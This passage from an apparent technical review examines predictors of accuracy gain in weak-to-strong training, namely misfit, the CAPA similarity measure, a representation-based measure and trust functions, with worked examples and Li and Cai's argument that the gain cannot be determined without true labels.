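The observed agreement uses the models' probabilities rather than only their chosen answers. The average accuracy is 79.2% for the supervisor and 75.1% for the starting student. On two-class tasks, independent models with these accuracies would agree on 64.7% of items. If the observed agreement is 80%, the similarity is 0.43.

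Across the 180 runs, the correlation between similarity and the student's improvement is −0.85, and the relation is negative for every pair of models. Students gained most on the tasks where their mistakes differed most from the supervisor's. The claim about misfit similarly links a larger difference between the models to a larger gain.

Much of the correlation reflects accuracy, though. Because improvement is measured from the student's starting accuracy, a poor starting student has more room to improve, whatever its similarity to the supervisor. Goel and colleagues therefore computed a partial correlation, which removes the variation explained by the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the starting student, and got −0.35. Similarity thus accounts for about 12% of the variation that the accuracy difference leaves unexplained. The plots of gain against misfit lack this control,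 which here removes most of the apparent effect.

The partial correlation is the same for the gain over the supervisor. That gain equals the improvement over the starting student minus the accuracy difference. The partial correlation already controls for the accuracy difference, so subtracting it does not change the result. This reasoning does not apply to the figure of −0.85.

Goel and colleagues report that the partial correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.01). But they found that similarity depends mostly on the task and varies little between pairs of models on the same task, so the 180 runs are closer to 15 independent observations than to 180. With 15 observations, a partial correlation of −0.35 or stronger would arise by chance about one time in five, but one of −0.85 would still be very unlikely. Similarity is also little help in choosing a supervisor or a student for a given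 task, because it hardly changes from pair to pair.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* covers the choice of supervisor. It reports three sets of experiments, each with one strong student:

| Tasks | Student | Number of supervisors | What the student trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop | MolBERT | 150 | head |
| two datasets of moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 | head |
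| SciQ, Amazon Polarity, CosmosQA | Qwen-7B | 28 | whole network |

For each supervisor, the experimenters used the two models' representations to estimate how much the student can learn that the supervisor cannot. In theory, the student picks up the supervisor's mistakes on what only the student can learn. The estimate had a strong rank correlation with the student's final error on the datasets tested, including those where the whole network was fine-tuned. On CosmosQA, among models with smaller representations, the estimate ranked the students well, but the size of the supervisor's representation did not.

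The relation holds within each dataset, but the theory gives no reason to expect the same scale across datasets. The bound on the student's inherited error is the square of the measure computed from the two models' representations, multiplied by the average squared label, which is constant within a dataset but differs between datasets. The measure also depends on two adjustable settings, which determine how much of each representation counts and how strong the regularization is. Testing whether the relation carries over to new tasks would mean fixing both settings on some tasks and using them unchanged on others.

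Ranking students by final error can also give a different order from ranking them by gain. If one supervisor has an error of 0.40 and its student 0.20, and another supervisor has an error of 0.25 and its student 0.15, the first pair has the larger gain (0.20 versus 0.10), but the second student has the lower error.

Neither study reports how well a line fitted on some tasks predicts the gain on the others. The direct test would be to fit a line relating relative gain to relative misfit on all tasks but one, predict the gain on the remaining task, and repeat this for each task. The fitted line would have to beat two simpler predictions, one that sets gain equal to misfit and one that uses only the supervisor's error.

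A relation that passes this test on current models could still fail on later ones. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If the trend continues, future supervisors and students will make more similar mistakes than the pairs in these experiments, and using the fitted line to predict their accuracy gains would require extrapolating beyond the data.

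## Predicting the gain without true labels

Misfit can be measured without true labels, so it could in principle predict the gain on tasks that have none. Charikar and colleagues' rule for choosing a supervisor can't be used on those tasks, because it also requires the supervisor's error.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Under squared error, the average square of the truth is part of both models' errors, so it cancels out of the gain:

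gain = average of *w*² − average of *s*² − 2 × average of *t* × (*w* − *s*)

This is true of any supervisor and any student. We can estimate the first two averages from unlabelled data, but the third contains the truth *t*. If the student is an exactly fitted, unrestricted linear head, the first two terms add up to the misfit, which gives the formula for the case where the student cannot express the truth.

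Li and Cai construct an example in which the third average determines the sign of the gain. Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent features, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can express any combination of *u* and *z* but cannot use *v*. The supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student's best fit is therefore 2*u* + *z*, and the misfit is the average of *v*², which is 1. The truth is either *u*/2 + *v* or its negative.

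| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*/2 + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 | −1 |
| −*u*/2 − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 | 3 |

When the truth is *u*/2 + *v*, the supervisor uses *v* correctly and the student loses accuracy by dropping it. When the truth is −*u*/2 − *v*, the supervisor has the sign of *v* wrong, and the student gains accuracy by dropping it.

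Without true labels, the experimenter has the same inputs, weak labels and student in both worlds. Training more students on the weak labels doesn't help, because they would also be the same in both. Any method of guessing the sign of the gain therefore has the same chance of answering "positive" in each world, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

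The student in this example is a reasonable choice. If it trained on true labels, its error would be 1 in either world, far below the supervisor's. So knowing that the student has the better representation overall isn't enough to determine the sign of the gain.

The two worlds also give the smallest and largest gains possible at this misfit. The part of the truth that the student cannot express has a mean square, ε, of 1, so the earlier range for the gain, misfit ± 2√(ε × misfit), runs from −1 to 3. Li and Cai prove that an experimenter who knows only ε and the unlabelled data cannot narrow this range.

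### Estimating the missing average

The gain depends on the truth only through the average of *t* × (*w* − *s*). An experimenter can estimate this average by collecting true labels for a few items, multiplying each label by the supervisor's prediction minus the student's, and averaging the products. In the example, one label is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the product is 0.5 or 1.5 on every item if the truth is *u*/2 + *v*, and −0.5 or −1.5 if it is the opposite.

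More labels are necessary when the truth could be any function. Li and Cai prove that, for one supervisor and *n* labelled items, the estimated gain differs from the true gain by at most

2τ√(2 ln(2/δ)/*n*)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here τ is a limit on how widely the products vary, and it is 0.5 in the example. With 100 labels, the estimate is then within 0.27 of the true gain with 95% probability. The number of labels needed to find the sign of the gain grows with the inverse square of its size, so a gain half as large takes four times as many. It doesn't depend directly on the size of the student's representation, so a student with 768 weights in its head doesn't need 768 labels.

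The experimenter could also use the labels to measure both models' errors directly and subtract one from the other. In the example, this needs 13 times as many labels for the same precision if the truth is *u*/2 + *v*, and 29 times as many if it is the opposite. It also estimates the averages of *w*² and *s*² from the few labelled items, although the unlabelled data already provide them precisely. Direct measurement can need fewer labels when both models are close to the truth, because the difference between their errors then varies little from item to item.

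With several supervisors, the number of labels needed depends on how similar the unfitted parts of the supervisors' labels are. Li and Cai simulated how many labels it takes to get the sign of every supervisor's gain right at least 90% of the time. When the unfitted parts were identical, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for either 2 or 256 supervisors. When they were independent, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

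### Assumptions that can replace labels

If a linear head is fitted exactly and can represent the true function, the misfit perfectly predicts the gain, but unlabelled data are not enough to confirm the second condition.

Even a perfect forecast of the gain may not show which supervisor to use. Suppose the truth is *u*/2, which the student can express, and a second supervisor predicts −2*u* + *z* − *v*. Both supervisors produce a misfit and a gain of 1, but the first supervisor's student has an error of 3.25 and the second's has an error of 7.25. If the truth is −*u*/2 instead, these errors are swapped, while the misfits and gains stay the same. Choosing between the students requires the average of *t* times the difference between their predictions, which is another quantity that is unknown without true labels.

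Knowing how the supervisor learned can also help. Suppose its predictions are the exact least-squares fit of the truth on its own features. The predictions then show the part of the truth that those features can express, and only the remaining part, *r*, is unknown. For a student that is an exactly fitted linear head,

gain = 2 × average of *r* × *s* − misfit

If the student's predictions also lie entirely within the supervisor's features, the average is zero and the gain is minus the misfit. The supervisor is already the best fit those features allow, so a positive gain requires the student's predictions to have a component outside them.

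Li and Cai call that outside part leakage. For several supervisors with known training rules, they prove that unlabelled data determine all the gains only if none of the students' predictions have leakage. For a single least-squares supervisor, an experimenter can therefore calculate the gain without labels only if it is zero or negative. Real language models don't follow a known equation this simple, and Li and Cai acknowledge that unlabelled data cannot verify such an equation.

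### Other losses and fully fine-tuned students

Li and Cai's theorems apply to squared error and to students that all use the same linear learning rule, with settings that do not depend on the labels. The linear rule matters most when an experimenter combines the labels of several supervisors. Li and Cai leave other losses as an open problem, and all their experiments use synthetic data.

The basic obstacle is more general, since the formula for the gain with one supervisor holds for every student, including a fully fine-tuned one. Cross-entropy has a similar formula. If *t*, *w* and *s* are probabilities of "yes", then

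gain = average of *t* × (logit *s* − logit *w*) + average of ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *w*))

Unlabelled data give only the second average. If the student and supervisor disagree on 15% of yes-or-no questions, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 15 points below the supervisor's to 15 points above it.

These arguments rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible set of true labels, but a forecast could still usually work, because the true labels of ordinary tasks may follow patterns that an experimenter can learn from labeled tasks. Two other proposed predictors, both available earlier than misfit, rely on such patterns.

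| Predictor | When it is available | Need for true labels | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | after the student has trained on weak labels | none | not with supervisor accuracy alone |
| Similarity of predictions (Goel and colleagues) | after the supervisor's training, before the student's training on weak labels | to adjust for the models' accuracy | the accuracy difference between the models, but not misfit |
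| Measure from representations (*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*) | before fine-tuning either model | none to compute it, but some to tune its settings | model size, but neither misfit nor supervisor accuracy |

### Similarity before training

CAPA, the similarity measure of Goel and colleagues, is short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. Its formula, given earlier, combines an observed and an expected agreement. The observed agreement is the probability that two answers match if one comes at random from each model's probabilities. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the observed agreement on that question is

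0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

An average over all the questions gives the agreement for the task.

The expected agreement is that of two independent models. Let *a* and *b* be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and let *k* be the number of options. If each independent model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong options, then

expected agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1)

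A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

An experimenter can compute the observed agreement without true labels, but not *a* or *b*. Measures such as the KL divergence need no labels, but they don't adjust for accuracy, so two accurate models tend to look similar whatever mistakes they make.

CAPA, like misfit, depends on confidence. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its own answer a probability of 0.9. The CAPA between this model and an exact copy is only 0.60, even though they make all the same mistakes. It would be 1 if both gave their answers a probability of 1.

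CAPA's correlation with the student's improvement weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy difference between the supervisor and the starting student. If both figures cover the same runs, the accuracy difference alone must have had a correlation of at least about 0.82 with the improvement. It would then explain at least two thirds of the variation in the improvement, and adding CAPA could explain at most another 4 percentage points.

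The accuracy difference is therefore a strong baseline, and it needs almost the same labels as CAPA.

Goel and colleagues contrast CAPA with misfit without comparing them quantitatively, noting that misfit can be measured only after weak-to-strong training. CAPA can be measured beforehand, which is an advantage because an experimenter could rule out unpromising tasks before training a student on them. But CAPA's correlation with the gain doesn't show that switching to a less similar supervisor would increase the gain. Goel and colleagues say that establishing this would require making a model less similar to another without harming its abilities, which is an open problem.

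### A measure from the two representations

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derives its measure from what each model's representation allows a linear head to learn. The calculation uses *n* unlabelled inputs:

1. Run both pretrained models on the inputs. Keep only the parts of each representation that vary most between inputs.
2. For each model, build a table with *n* rows and *n* columns that contains the inner product of the representations for every pair of inputs. Divide it by *n* and call the result *K*.
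3. Calculate *P* = *K*(*K* + β*I*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the regularization. Multiplying any list of *n* labels by *P* gives the values that a ridge-regression head would fit to them.
4. Multiply the student's *P* by (*I* − the supervisor's *P*). For any list of labels, the result is the part that the supervisor's head cannot fit but the student's head can.
5. Find the largest factor by which this product can multiply the length of a list of labels. That factor, which lies between 0 and 1, is the measure.

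When the measure is near 0, the student can learn almost nothing that the supervisor cannot, so it inherits few of the supervisor's mistakes. The measure sets an upper limit on this inherited error, which is the average squared difference between a student trained on weak labels and the same student trained on true labels.

In the earlier example with one useful feature per model, the measure equals the square root of the supervisor's error.

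| Supervisor's error | Measure | Student's error | Misfit and gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The measure ranks the students' errors correctly, but an experimenter would also need the supervisor's error to predict the gains from it. The misfit predicts the gains but not the order of the errors.

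The measure has no information about the truth, so it too would have the same value in both of Li and Cai's worlds, although the student's error is 4.25 in one and 8.25 in the other. It can still rank supervisors on a real task if a supervisor whose representation covers more of what the student can learn usually passes fewer mistakes on to the student.

The 150 supervisors in the molecular experiments had one of three widths and 1 to 50 epochs of pretraining. Some narrow supervisors produced better students than wider ones, probably because the narrow ones had more pretraining, and the measure reflected this. The calculation used the same settings on all three molecular datasets. In the experiments with text-embedding models, it used the same settings on both datasets of moral judgements.

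The representations of fully fine-tuned students change during training, so for these students the measure was computed from the pretrained models' activations across layers, scaled layer by layer, using only the entries that varied most. Using only the last layer gave worse results. On SciQ and Amazon Polarity, as on CosmosQA, the measure predicted the gain better than the size of the supervisor's representation did.

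The correlations reported for the three fine-tuning datasets are probably too optimistic, because each comes from the best of 98 combinations of settings, and finding the best one requires true labels to measure the students' actual errors. The worst combination still gave a rank correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets. With 28 supervisors, a correlation that strong would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. An experimenter without labels would have to choose the settings in advance, so 0.6 is a more cautious guide to what the measure can achieve.

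The more important missing comparison is with the supervisor's accuracy. A more accurate supervisor usually produces a more accurate student, and in the one-feature example the measure contains the same information as the supervisor's error. The measure would still be useful if it only matched that baseline, because it doesn't need labels. If it did better, that would also show that the representations contain information about inheritance that accuracy does not.

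### Labels from another dataset

An experimenter may have no true labels for the task of interest but many for a similar one. *Trust Functions* trains a small neural network on such a labelled dataset to predict whether each of the supervisor's answers is correct, using the supervisor's internal activations. It uses the predictions to filter weak labels on a new dataset, not to forecast the gain.

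A network that estimates how often the supervisor is right could in principle be used to forecast the accuracy gain on yes-or-no tasks. The gain is disagreement × (2*p* − 1), where *p* is the share of disagreements in which the student is right. If the network estimates that the supervisor is right on 40% of the questions on which the two models disagree, its estimate of *p* is 60%. If the models disagree on 13% of all questions, the forecast gain is 2.6 points.

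The forecast would be sensitive to errors in those estimates. The network's average calibration error was 0.03 on general-knowledge questions and 0.11 to 0.14 on mathematics. An error of 0.03 in *p* would change the forecast by 0.8 points, and an error of 0.14 would change it by 3.6 points, more than the average gain of 3.3 points over the supervisor in Goel and colleagues' experiment. The errors may also be larger on the disagreements than on the whole dataset. The network's predictions also became less reliable when the answer format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.
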